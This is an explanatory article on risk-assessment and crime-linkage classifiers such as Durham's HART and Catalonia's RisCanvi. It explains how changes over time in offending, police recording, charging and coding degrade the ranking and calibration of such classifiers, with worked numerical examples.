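# Classifiers trained on past criminal cases and tested on later years

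## What do these classifiers predict, and why does the date of the test matter?

Police forces, prisons and courts use classifiers to help with decisions about crimes and the people who commit them. A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category, or gives the probability that it belongs there. Developers train it on past cases with recorded outcomes, and officials then apply it to new cases, which may arise years after the last training case. Laws, police priorities and offenders' habits change in the meantime. A model that did well on the past cases may therefore do worse in use, and only a test on later cases can reveal this.

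One such model was the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed with University of Cambridge criminologists and installed in its custody suites in mid-2016. After an arrest, a custody officer must decide whether to bail the suspect, hold them, prosecute, or deal with the offence out of court. HART forecast whether the suspect would offend in the next 24 months. High risk meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, moderate risk meant a lesser one, and low risk meant none. According to Urwin's thesis from inside the force, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), the developers built 509 decision trees from about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Each tree works through a branching series of questions about the suspect and casts one vote,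 and the category with the most votes becomes the forecast.

HART's developers wanted it to pick out the moderate-risk suspects who could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme, according to Oswald, Grace and colleagues in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018). Suspects who completed the programme avoided prosecution, and those forecast as high-risk could not join. Fair Trials, a campaign group that wants a ban on such tools, reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* that Durham police assessed 12,200 people with HART between 2016 and 2021. Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that the force stopped using HART in September 2020.

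When HART went live, the newest case in its training data was already three and a half years old. A suspect taken into custody in the summer of 2016 received a forecast for the period up to the summer of 2018, based on patterns in arrests going back to January 2008. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who built the model, says in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that a human officer might adapt at once when the force gives priority to, say, hate crime, but an algorithm may not.

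### Cases, features and labels

These classifiers learn from a table in which each row is a case. Most columns hold features, the facts available at the time of the decision, and one column holds the label, the outcome to predict. The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained* gives a simplified example with two features, age and number of prior arrests, and one label, a new arrest within two years. Training sets the model's weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

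HART is a risk assessment instrument. Such tools estimate a person's chance of arrest, reoffending or missing a court date. Each case in HART is a custody event, so someone the police bring in three times in a year counts as three cases, each with an updated age, postcode and record. HART uses 34 features, most of them about past offending.

Prisons use similar tools later in the process. RisCanvi has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009, and Singh and Castillo (2026) study it in detail in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Each case in their study is a release from prison. The 43 features come from the prisoner's last evaluation, usually six to nine months before release. Of these, 20 can never improve, such as the age at which the person first offended, and 23 can, such as education.

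These tools define reoffending differently. HART's label covers any offence within two years. California's parole tool estimates the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release, under a regulation reproduced in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). RisCanvi's label requires that the person enter prison to serve a new sentence within five years. Even a return to prison does not prove that someone reoffended, as Singh and Castillo point out, because courts are slow and some people go back for a crime they committed before their first term.

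All of these labels come from official records, which may differ from what people actually did. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, stress that the data depend on what people report, what police record and whom prosecutors charge. HART used only data from Durham's own systems, so an offence in a neighbouring force's area affected neither the features nor the label.

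Crime linkage is the different task of judging whether one offender committed two or more crimes. Investigators use it when they have no DNA or fingerprints to connect the scenes, and they rely on behaviour, such as the approach to the victim or the use of a weapon. Here a case is a pair of offences. Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network*, trained a linkage model on a database of violent and sexual offences that the UK's National Crime Agency maintains. The model uses 446 yes/no features for each offence, plus the distance and time between the two offences. A "no" can also mean that nobody recorded the information.

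The label for a pair of crimes is "same offender" or "different offenders", and researchers have it only for crimes that the police have solved. Statisticians call labels selective when outcomes are available for only some cases. Bail decisions also produce selective labels, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Classifiers of court decisions usually take their features from text, such as the words and phrases in the statement of facts, sometimes together with the name of the court or the article of law at issue. The label is the court's ruling, for example whether the state violated the applicant's rights or whether an appeal succeeded. A new statute or precedent therefore affects the label directly, whereas it affects a label based on arrests only through the conduct of police and offenders.

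### Training sets and test sets

Developers fit a classifier to a training set of past cases. They then measure how well it works on a test set of cases left out of the fitting, because a flexible model also picks up accidental patterns in the training data that will not recur. They usually split the cases at random, training on perhaps 80% of the archive and testing on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits until each part of the data has served once as the test set.

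Splitting cases at random into training and test sets ignores their dates. If the developers of HART, Durham's model, had split their 104,000 custody events this way, the test set would have come from 2008 to 2012, with the same mixture of laws, police priorities and recording habits as the training set. HART is a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and the built-in accuracy check for random forests also ignores dates. Each tree is trained without some randomly chosen cases, and developers use those cases to estimate the model's accuracy.

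An out-of-time test uses only cases that occurred after all the training cases. Urwin ran the finished model on all 14,882 custody events of 2013, compared the forecasts with what followed, and found lower accuracy than the built-in check had indicated. She was writing in 2016, and 2013 was the latest full year she could use. Each suspect was followed for two years, so the outcomes for 2013 were not complete until the end of 2015. This wait for outcomes is called the label delay. It is longer in Catalonia, where the labels for 2019 releases were not complete until 2024.

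The base rate is the share of cases that have the outcome. In Durham's training data, about 11% of custody events were followed by a serious offence within two years, 49% by a lesser one and 40% by none. In crime linkage the base rate is tiny. The National Crime Agency data contain 11,970 usable solved offences, which make more than 71 million possible pairs, and nearly all of those pairs involve different offenders.

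### Ranking and probabilities

A classifier can be good in two separate ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination here means ranking cases with the outcome above cases without it, not unfair treatment. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of 100 people with a forecast of 20%, about 20 go on to have the outcome. Kent and colleagues observe that research on risk tools has largely overlooked calibration.

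Suppose a parole board releases ten prisoners, and a model has given each a probability of being arrested again within two years.

| Prisoner | Model's probability | New arrest within two years? | Probability after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | yes | 48% |
| B | 90% | yes | 45% |
| C | 84% | yes | 42% |
| D | 70% | no | 35% |
| E | 60% | no | 30% |
| F | 56% | no | 28% |
| G | 50% | no | 25% |
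| H | 40% | no | 20% |
| I | 30% | no | 15% |
| J | 24% | no | 12% |

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Three of the prisoners here were rearrested and seven were not, which makes 21 pairs. The rearrested prisoner has the higher score in every pair, so the AUC is 1, a perfect ranking. If D had been rearrested and C had not, one pair would be in the wrong order and the AUC would be 20/21, or about 0.95. A model that ranked at random would have an average AUC of 0.5.

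The ten probabilities add up to 600%, which means six expected arrests, but there were three. The average forecast is 60%, twice the base rate of 30%. The AUC doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the ranking is perfect.

Halving every number, as in the last column, lowers the average to 30% and keeps the order the same. This is a crude form of recalibration, which means adjusting a model's probabilities to recent outcomes without relearning its ranking. Retraining means fitting the model again on data that include newer cases, and it can change the order. Matching the average is the weakest kind of calibration. A stricter check groups cases with similar probabilities and compares forecast with outcome in each group. Ten people are too few for that, because three people rated at about 45% could all be arrested again by chance, whereas three hundred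 could not.

Which property matters depends on who is using the model. An analyst in a crime linkage unit works down a list of offence pairs until time runs out, so the true links need to be near the top. The model of Zhan and colleagues serves this purpose, although its score is not a true probability. It computes a distance D between two offences and converts it to exp(−D/β), where β is a constant of about 3.3, so a distance of 1 gives a score of 0.74. The formula doesn't use the share of pairs at that distance that had the same offender, and because the base rate is tiny, that share may be far lower than 0.74. This matters little to the analyst as long as nobody reads the score as a 74% chance that the two offences are linked.

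Errors in the probabilities matter more to a judge or a parole board. Say the board in the example had refused release to anyone with a 40% or higher probability of a new arrest. Using the model's original figures, it would have kept eight of the ten in prison, including five who were not arrested again. Using the halved figures, it would have kept only the three who were.

The same dependence exists when the official never sees a number. RisCanvi applies thresholds to the predicted risk to sort prisoners into low, medium and high, and staff use those levels in the evaluations that judges consider in parole requests. If the probabilities drift upwards, some prisoners rated "high" will be less dangerous than the judge supposes.

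### Three kinds of change

Temporal distribution shift is any change over time in the cases, the outcomes or the relation between them. Case-mix shift, or covariate shift, is a change in the features of the cases while the risk for given features stays the same. If a police force stops arresting first-time shoplifters, for example, the people in custody will have longer records on average, but a person with a given record will be as likely to reoffend as before. Base-rate shift, or label shift, is a change in how common the outcome is while the features of cases with each outcome stay the same. This happens when a linkage unit starts entering many more one-off offences in its database, so that true links become a smaller share of all pairs. Concept shift is a change in the expected outcome for a case with given features, as when a supreme court overturns a precedent and an appeal that would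 have failed last year succeeds on identical facts.

Different kinds of shift do different damage and take different amounts of time to notice. A base-rate shift, for example, can make the probabilities inaccurate but leave the ranking intact. An agency can detect a case-mix shift as soon as the new cases arrive, since it needs only their features. Concept shift is harder to detect because the relation between features and outcomes is not directly observable, as Yao, Tang and colleagues note in *When the Past Misleads* (2025), a study of prediction from student records. An agency using a risk tool has to wait for the labels. If the relation between prisoners' features and their return to prison changed in Catalonia this year, a five-year label would not reveal the full extent of the change until five years after the last of this year's releases.

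## What changes in criminal case records from one year to the next?

A row in a training table begins with something a person did. A victim or witness then has to tell the police, an officer has to log the report as a crime, and someone has to turn the file into columns. Detectives may find a suspect, a prosecutor may bring a charge, and the label is known only when the follow-up period ends. Events drop out at every stage, and which ones drop out varies from year to year, so two years' records can differ even if people behaved the same in both.

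A hypothetical city has 1,000 assaults in each of two years. In the first year, victims report 40% of them and the police record 80% of the reports, which gives 320 recorded assaults. In the second year, victims report 46% and the police record 90%, which gives 414. Recorded assaults rise by 29% although the actual number stays the same. These percentages are realistic, and a classifier trained on the records cannot distinguish this rise from a real one.

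### Offending

People's conduct changes, sometimes a great deal. The Public Policy Institute of California examined individual arrest histories in the state from 1980 to 2020. It counted only violent felonies, because police have less discretion over those arrests and because California's many criminal justice reforms had not directly targeted them. Between 1994 and 2019, the arrest rate for these crimes fell from 1,712 to 840 per 100,000 residents aged 18 to 22, but rose among people in their late thirties and older.

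Risk assessment instruments rely on age, and the relation between age and arrest can change. Criminologists have long found that offending rises through adolescence, peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then declines. In California this pattern broke down within a decade. The violent felony arrest rate of 18-year-olds fell from 1,299 per 100,000 in 2010 to 689 in 2019. It was below the rate of 25-year-olds by 2012, 30-year-olds by 2014 and 35-year-olds by 2016. A classifier trained on arrests from the early 2000s would treat youth as a sign of higher risk, but by 2016 the figures for the whole population showed the opposite. This is a concept shift, because the risk associated with a given feature had changed. These are rates per resident, however. A custody tool such as Durham's HART scores only people whom the police have already arrested, and the pattern by age may differ among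 them.

PPIC's researchers think recent generations probably offend less at every age they have reached so far, and doubt that the effect of ageing itself has changed. Californians born in 1993 or later have a violent felony arrest rate 20 to 25% lower than that of earlier generations. If the researchers are right, the 2019 figures peak around the age of 30 because people who were 30 that year belonged to a more violent generation than people who were 18. A model that uses a person's age but not their year of birth cannot separate the effect of age from that of generation.

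Offending can also change in a simpler way, with rates rising by similar proportions among young and old, which is close to a pure base-rate shift. Between 1984 and 1994, California's violent felony arrest rate rose 69% for adults aged 18 to 52, from 582 to 986 per 100,000, and 62% for those aged 18 to 22, from 1,054 to 1,712. A model built in 1984 would therefore have predicted the average age of people arrested in 1994 about correctly.

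The people arrested changed less. The recent fall came from fewer people being arrested for violent felonies, while the number of offences per arrested person rose by about 5%. An agency that deals only with arrested people would therefore see a smaller, slightly more active group. This is a case-mix shift if people with a given record carry the same risk as before.

The pandemic brought a much faster change. In their work on crime linkage, Zhan and colleagues cite research by Jessica Woodhams, one of their co-authors, and others, which found that the number and characteristics of sexual offences by strangers in the UK fluctuated with public health measures. The mix of cases may have changed because some kinds of offender stayed at home while others carried on as before. The same men may also have altered how and where they approached victims, making one man's attacks before and after a lockdown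 less alike. This second change would be a concept shift, and it would do more harm to a linkage model because the model relies on offenders' consistency.

### Reporting and recording

Governments estimate unreported crime by asking samples of the public about crimes against them and whether they told the police. In the main American survey, the National Crime Victimization Survey, 40% of violent victimisations came to police attention in 2020 and 46% in 2021. If victims of every kind become more willing to call the police, the recorded base rate rises and little else changes. But if the increase comes mostly from one group, such as people assaulted by a partner, men with a history of domestic violence will appear to have become more dangerous relative to burglars, and a classifier trained before the change will rank them too low.

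Police don't record every crime reported to them, and the share they record can change over time. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales compared a sample of reports with police records. It estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, about 800,000 a year. The failure rate was highest for violent offences, at about a third, and sexual offences, at about a quarter. Forces then tightened their procedures, and inspectors later estimated that they were recording more than 90% of reported crimes.

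HART learned from Durham's police records of earlier years and went live during this effort to improve recording. If Durham's recording improved as the national figures did, a suspect who hit someone in 2017 was more likely to count as a reoffender than one who did the same in 2010. The base rate of recorded reoffending would have risen, and it would have risen most for people prone to violence, because the recording gap had been widest for those offences.

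Counting rules also change. On 1 January 2021 the FBI switched its national crime statistics to the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS). The older system counted only the most serious offence in an incident, while NIBRS records up to ten, along with details of victims, suspects and weapons. Many police forces, including those of New York and Los Angeles, missed the deadline, which left large gaps in the national figures for 2021. By contrast, the Home Office changed its rules for England and Wales in 2023 so that when one person commits several crimes against the same victim, such as stalking and assault, police generally record only the most serious.

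Suppose a tool uses the number of recorded offences as a feature, and a police force begins to log every offence in an incident. A man who committed a robbery while carrying drugs used to have one offence on his record and now has two. The tool was trained on people with two offences who had been caught twice, so it scores him as if he had been too. People with two recorded offences are now less risky on average, because the group includes people whom the police have caught only once. The agency sees offence counts rise in its new cases, as it might in a case-mix shift, but in a case-mix shift people with two offences would be as risky as before. Unless someone at the agency remembers the new rule, the agency will need data on outcomes to tell the two apart.

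Gaps in old records can affect a classifier's features for decades. PPIC's researchers left juveniles out of their main comparisons because they could not tell whether the state's system had included juvenile arrests consistently. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), a study of arrests in Illinois, drops arrests before age 17 for the oldest people it covers because record-keeping at the time was incomplete. Many tools, including RisCanvi, use the age at which someone first offended. If a man of 45 and a man of 25 were both first arrested at 14, but no record survives of the older man's teenage arrests, he will seem to have started at 18 or later, and the tool will probably rate the younger man as the greater risk.

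### From a file to columns

The database behind Zhan and colleagues' linkage model runs on ViCLAS, the Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System, which the Royal Canadian Mounted Police designed and police in several European countries also use. In the version that Canadian researchers tested, an officer reads the case file and fills in a 38-page booklet with 156 questions on topics such as the victim, offender, scene and weapon. Zhan and colleagues coded the answers as columns of ones and zeros. A 1 means that someone observed and recorded the attribute. If the attribute is a knife, a 0 can mean that the offender had none, that the victim could not see whether he had one, or that the officer skipped the question.

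About 91% of the entries are zeros, which makes any two offences look similar. If the 1s in two unrelated files fell independently, the files would still agree on at least 84% of their columns, almost entirely because both had a 0 there. Two offences can therefore look like a match merely because little was recorded about either.

Snook, Luther and colleagues (2012), in *The Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System*, tested how often officers agree that an item is present. They gave ten Canadian crime investigators the same real file, a 29-page interview with a victim and a three-page report, and asked each to complete the booklet. They then compared the officers in pairs. For each question, they took the pairs in which at least one officer had marked an item as present and calculated how often the other had marked it too. For example, if two of four officers tick "knife", there are six pairs.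 One pair agrees that there was a knife, four disagree, and the pair in which neither ticked it does not count, so agreement is one in five, or 20%.

Average agreement across 106 questions was 31%. Only 11 questions reached 80%, which the researchers took as the minimum for trusting coded data. These included the victim's gender and the offender's hair colour, which are either too common or too easily changed to link crimes. Agreement was below 25% on the questions that seem most useful for linking crimes, such as the sexual acts and the kind of deception the offender used, and it was 2.36% on the weapon questions.

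The study used ten officers and one file, so its exact figures should not carry much weight. An earlier study with 237 officers and short written scenarios found agreement above 80% on weapons, perhaps because a short scenario leaves less room for doubt, but its overall result was no better. For a sexual assault case, agreement was 25% when the researchers left out items that both officers had marked absent, and 88% when they included them. The many items marked absent inflate the agreement between officers, just as they inflate the similarity between unrelated crimes.

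Zhan and colleagues report that agreement between officers on weapons has a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 for the broad class, such as a blade or a firearm, and 0.19 to 0.34 for the specific weapon. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They credit these numbers to Snook and colleagues, whose submitted manuscript gives only percentages for agreement between officers, so the exact kappas need a better source. Officers still plausibly agree more easily on "blade" than on "machete", and Zhan and colleagues merged 16 weapon columns into four for this reason.

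Coding that is equally careless every year adds noise that makes linkage harder in all years, including the training years, so a random split will reflect it. If coding improves or gets worse, it causes a problem specific to later years. Six of Snook's ten officers had never been trained on the booklet and only one knew that a guide to it existed, so their coding could have improved a lot.

Suppose an offender carries a knife in every attack, and officers record it 50% of the time in the early years but 90% of the time after a training course. The knife will appear in both records for 25% of pairs of his early attacks (0.5 × 0.5), 81% of pairs of his later attacks, and 45% of pairs with one early and one late attack. His habits haven't changed, but a shared or missing knife is now stronger or weaker evidence that one man committed both crimes, which is a concept shift. The shift also affects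 pairs that span the two periods, which an analyst looking for a long series would particularly want to get right.

The National Crime Agency's staff enter a reported offence in the database only if the report contains enough behavioural detail. Zhan and colleagues compared the ages and occupations of victims and suspects in the reports with those in the database and found no significant differences, but they could not compare behaviour in this way. If the unit became busier and required more detail, the case mix would change because staff would leave out the least detailed reports.

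### Solving and charging

Linkage models learn only from solved crimes, which are a selective sample. Zhan and colleagues' main data contain 22,282 offences from 1990 to 2021, of which police had solved 12,625 (57%). In a later batch, from 2021 to 2025, police had solved 1,165 of 2,137 (55%). A pair of offences has a known label only if police have solved both, so only about 32% of pairs in the main data and 30% in the later batch have one.

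These similar percentages are less reassuring than they look, because police had up to three decades to solve the older crimes and at most a few years to solve the newer ones. The solved crimes are also not a random sample. According to Zhan and colleagues, most known series were identified from DNA found at more than one scene or from the outcomes of criminal cases, and offenders in unsolved crimes may behave differently. A crime that appears to be a one-off may belong to an unnoticed series. Known series last 2,847 days on average, nearly eight years, so a batch covering 2021 to 2025 is too short to contain a typical series in full.

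A change in police's ability to solve crimes can alter the training set even if offending stays the same. Suppose careful offenders, who try to leave no trace, commit 100 attacks a year, and careless offenders commit another 100. Police solve 10 of the attacks by careful offenders and 50 of those by careless ones, so careful offenders make up 17% of the solved cases. Then a laboratory finds a way to get DNA from smaller samples, and police solve 40 of the attacks by careful offenders and 50 of the others. Careful offenders now make up 44% of the solved cases, which is a case-mix shift in the labelled data. A model trained on the earlier years learned mostly from attacks by careless offenders, but analysts will use it on unsolved crimes, where careful offenders are over-represented.

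Prosecutors' decisions affect any tool whose label is a charge or a conviction. In England and Wales, about 16% of recorded crimes led to a charge or summons in the year to March 2015, and under 6% did in the year to March 2022. Part of the fall occurred because police forces had begun recording many crimes they once left out, which were often hard to prosecute. A tool that predicted new charges would have overestimated them by the end of this period even if people reoffended just as often. This would be a base-rate shift only if charging rates had fallen equally across offences. That is unlikely, because a shop theft on camera is easier to prove than an assault with no witnesses.

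Agencies' own programmes can also change case records. Suspects in Durham who completed the Checkpoint programme avoided prosecution, so in any new tool's training data drawn from prosecution records, they will have shorter histories than suspects who did the same things before the programme existed.

Bail data include outcomes only for defendants whom judges release. If a court starts to release defendants whom it used to jail, their outcomes appear in the data for the first time. A model trained on earlier years predicts those outcomes from the most similar defendants who were released earlier. Judges may have released those earlier defendants for reasons the data don't record, such as a relative who came to court and offered a place to stay. In that case, the model's predictions for the newly released defendants will be too optimistic. If a court becomes stricter, the new outcomes cover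 only the safest defendants, and the agency stops learning about the rest.

The outcome is the last item added to a case record, and it depends on where and for how long researchers look for arrests. *Cohort Profile* (Sampson, Kirk and Bucci, 2022) describes a long-term study of a representative sample of Chicago children, drawn in the mid-1990s. The project searched Illinois criminal records for 1,057 of the participants by name and date of birth, four times between 2015 and early 2021, and found at least one arrest for 381 of them. The records cover every police department in Illinois but none elsewhere. At the time of the 2012 and 2013 interviews, 88% of the participants lived in Illinois, as did 80% of those who answered the 2021 survey. A participant who moves to Indiana and is arrested only there counts as never arrested, and more people move as the follow-up gets longer.

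Court delays have a similar effect on labels that count reoffending only if it led to a sentence. If trials start to take a year longer, some people who reoffend within RisCanvi's five-year window will be sentenced after it closes. The recorded reoffending rate will fall, then recover once the courts catch up.

### Behaviour or enforcement?

Arrest figures reflect both what people do and how the police respond. The best-known attempt to separate the two is the Chicago project, which followed people born in different years as they grew up in the same city. Roland Neil and Robert Sampson compared participants born in the 1980s with those born in the mid-1990s, using arrests up to 2018. Harvard Gazette's *Best predictor of arrest rates?* (2021) reports that the older group's chance of arrest was 96% higher. Family background, neighbourhood and childhood behaviour did not explain the gap, which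 came from something about the years in which they grew up. Children born in the 1980s with high self-control had about the same arrest rates as children born in the 1990s with low self-control.

Neil and Sampson attributed about half of the gap to changes in law enforcement. Police have wide discretion over arrests for drugs and disorderly conduct. In Chicago, drug arrests fell by 90% and disorder arrests by nearly 100% between 1995 and 2020, according to Sampson's *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026). Neil and Sampson attributed the rest of the gap to changes in behaviour. The Harvard Gazette reports this half as the researchers' belief and lists possible causes, such as the regeneration of parts of the city, immigration, and phones and video games that kept young people indoors.

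The evidence for the enforcement half is therefore stronger. Arrest records leave out crimes that led to no arrest, so they can't by themselves show that people committed fewer crimes. If the behavioural half is partly what remains after accounting for enforcement, it will also include anything else that changed, such as victims' willingness to call the police or detectives' success in finding suspects. There is some evidence of a change in behaviour from outside the records. Sampson notes that the younger participants were less likely to use guns as adults. The fall in violent felony arrests in California also suggests a change in behaviour, since police have less choice about those arrests, although they too depend on reporting and on finding the offender.

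The even split appears in two later sources, but neither confirms it independently. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim that behaviour and enforcement mattered in roughly equal proportion. It cites the earlier analysis by Neil and Sampson, who are also among its co-authors. The Washington Free Beacon's *Crime and the Criminologists* quotes a book by Sampson to the same effect. The estimate therefore comes from one project in one city.

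More detailed figures from the same participants suggest that the split varies with the kind of offender. Neil, Sampson and Nagin sorted people by how their arrests rose and fell with age. About 4.5% fell into a group with persistently high rates. Between the ages of 17 and 24, members of this group born in the 1980s had 10.88 arrests each, and those born in the mid-1990s had 8.07. Drug arrests account for most of that difference:

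| Average arrests per person, ages 17 to 24, high-rate group | Born 1979–1988 | Born 1994–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 3.66 | 1.27 |
| Violence | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| Property | 2.38 | 2.27 |
| Other | 4.81 | 4.60 |

This probably reflects a change in drug policing, though fewer people may also have been selling drugs on the street. In the rest of the sample, the younger participants were much less likely to be in the middle group, whose arrests peak around age 19 and then decline (8.6% against 21%). This difference hardly changed when the researchers left out arrests that involved only drug charges, so drug arrests do not seem to explain it. Montana and colleagues also got nearly identical results when they dropped drug arrests from their test of arrest predictions.

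That finding is compatible with an enforcement share of one half, because Montana and colleagues predicted whether a person would be arrested at all. Someone with three drug arrests and one for theft is a "yes" with or without the drug arrests, so removing them lowers the number of arrests a lot but the number of people arrested only a little. Montana and colleagues also left disorder arrests in the data, and these had almost vanished by 2020. A change in drug policing would affect a label that counts arrests more than a yes/no label.

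Whichever cause was larger, the change in Chicago included a concept shift as well as a base-rate shift, because poverty became a weaker sign of a future arrest. About 70% of children from disadvantaged families born in the 1980s were arrested by their mid-twenties, compared with about a quarter of those born in the mid-1990s. The change for better-off children was moderate.

The reason arrest rates change matters to anyone who uses an arrest forecast to judge how dangerous people are, though not to an agency that only wants to forecast arrests, since the size of the error is the same. If people commit fewer crimes, a model trained on earlier years overstates both arrests and offending. If the police merely stop arresting people for drug possession, the model overstates arrests, but possession may be as common as ever. A crackdown is more worrying for the person being scored. People in the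 targeted neighbourhoods collect arrests faster than others who behave the same way, and a tool trained on those years will keep treating such records as evidence of risk after the crackdown has ended.

The cause of a change also affects how long it lasts. PPIC's researchers distinguish temporary swings in crime, which follow economic and social conditions, from differences between generations, which may persist as each generation ages. A police chief can reverse an enforcement policy within weeks. Montana and colleagues report that by 2023, many of the declines in arrests that the Chicago participants lived through had levelled off or reversed.

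## How does a shift damage ranking, and how does it damage probabilities?

Let X stand for the features of a case and Y for its outcome, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A table of past cases is a sample from the joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of features and outcome. This distribution breaks into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

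P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is the case mix, and P(Y | X) is the risk, meaning the probability of outcome Y for a case with features X. P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of features among cases with a given outcome. A case-mix shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), a base-rate shift changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y), and a concept shift changes P(Y | X).

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) points out for medical models that the two ways of writing the distribution correspond to ranking and calibration. The AUC, which measures ranking, compares cases that have the outcome with cases that lack it, so it depends only on P(X | Y), whereas calibration depends on P(Y | X).

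Base-rate shift and concept shift overlap, because a new base rate nearly always changes P(Y | X) too. For example, the risk for a given set of features falls when the outcome becomes rarer. The term "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes in P(Y | X) that a new base rate can't explain.

A hypothetical police force scores 1,000 suspects on one yes/no feature, whether they have a previous conviction. Half of them do. Within two years, the police arrest 60% of the suspects with a conviction again, and 20% of the others. The classifier has learned these rates correctly, so it gives suspects with a conviction a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2. Of the 400 people arrested again, 300 (75%) have a previous conviction, compared with 200 (33%) of the 600 who are not.

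The AUC is calculated over pairs of one person with a new arrest and one without. In 50% of these pairs (0.75 × 0.67), only the person with the new arrest has a conviction, so the order is right. In 42%, the two have the same score, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71.

### Base-rate shift

Some years later the force scores 1,600 suspects. Again 400 of them have a new arrest, and 300 of those have a conviction. The number without a new arrest has doubled to 1,200, and 400 of those have a conviction, also twice as many as before. The base rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the share with a conviction is still 75% among suspects with a new arrest and one third among those without.

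The AUC is still 0.71. There are twice as many pairs, but the share in the right order depends only on the 75% and the 33%. The argument holds for any number of features, because the share of cases above any threshold, both among those with the outcome and among those without, depends only on P(X | Y).

The predicted probabilities are now too high. Of the 700 suspects with a conviction, 300 (43%) have a new arrest, compared with a predicted 60%. Among the 900 others, 11% have a new arrest, compared with a predicted 20%.

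An agency can work out the right probabilities without counting each group again. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.60 has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Bayes' rule gives the odds for a case with features X:

P(Y=1 | X) / P(Y=0 | X) = [P(X | Y=1) / P(X | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The first bracket measures how much more common these features are among cases with the outcome than among cases without it. A base-rate shift leaves it alone. The second bracket is the odds of the base rate. Writing the equation once for the old period and once for the new one, and dividing, cancels the first bracket:

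new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

When the base rate falls from 40% to 25%, the base-rate odds fall from 0.667 to 0.333, so every case's odds halve. A score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 0.75, so the new probability is 0.75/1.75 = 0.43. A score of 0.20 becomes 0.11. Both new probabilities match the counts.

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, credits the general formula for this correction to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that statisticians knew a related special case by 1979. Banks use the formula to adjust the estimated chance that a borrower will default. Multiplying the probabilities themselves by a fixed factor, as when the ten prisoners' scores were halved, can give values above 1 when the base rate rises. If the base rate rose from 25% to 50%, doubling would turn 0.60 into 1.20, whereas the odds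 rule gives 0.82.

On the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the correction adds the same number to every case, here −0.69. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses an adjustment of this form, known as intercept-only recalibration, and chooses the number so that the average forecast matches the outcome rate in a pilot sample. Adding a constant never changes the order of the cases, so the AUC stays the same. The classifier's existing errors also remain, so if a suspect's odds were twice what they should have been, they still are after the correction. This follows from the derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025). The agency also needs the new base rate, which it can't learn until the label delay has passed.

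For officials who act on a yes/no flag, a base-rate shift changes the flag's precision, the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Suppose a tool flags 70% of the people who will have a new arrest (its sensitivity) and 30% of those who will not (its false positive rate). With a base rate of 40%, it correctly flags 280 of every 1,000 people and wrongly flags 180, so its precision is 61%. With a base rate of 25%, it correctly flags 175 and wrongly flags 225, so its precision falls to 44%. Sensitivity, false positive rate and AUC are the same in both cases, but at the lower base rate most flagged people will have no new arrest.

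*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* gives a real example of this pattern in a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The AUC was 0.708 in the patients used to build the model and 0.718 in a second group, where the condition was less common. The model overestimated the risk in the second group by about 1.04 on the log-odds scale, so a forecast of 50% should have been about 26%. The second group had only 100 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.576 to 0.831, so there is much stronger evidence that the probabilities were wrong than that the ranking stayed intact.

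### Case-mix shift

Now suppose the force stops arresting first-time offenders for minor offences, so that 90% of its 1,000 suspects have a conviction instead of 50%. People with a conviction still have a 60% risk and the others a 20% risk. Of the 900 with a conviction, 540 are arrested again, as are 20 of the 100 others, so the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

The AUC nevertheless falls to 0.57. Of the 560 people with a new arrest, 96% have a conviction, compared with 82% of the 440 without a new arrest. About 80% of the pairs with one person from each group are now ties, up from 42%. The suspects have become more alike, so the classifier has less to tell them apart by, even though nothing it learned is false.

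The same happens with finer scores. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated patients with one continuous feature and an outcome that followed a logistic regression, a model in which each feature adds its value times a coefficient to the log-odds. Cutting the spread of the feature by a quarter, with the coefficient unchanged, lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.88. If the case mix widens instead, the AUC of a correct model rises.

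A model stays calibrated after a case-mix shift only if it was right about every type of case that becomes more common. If a tool overestimates the risk of suspects over 60, few people will notice while that group makes up 1% of arrests, but the average forecast will be visibly too high if the group grows to 20%. The model also has to have seen such cases in training, because otherwise its forecasts for them are extrapolations.

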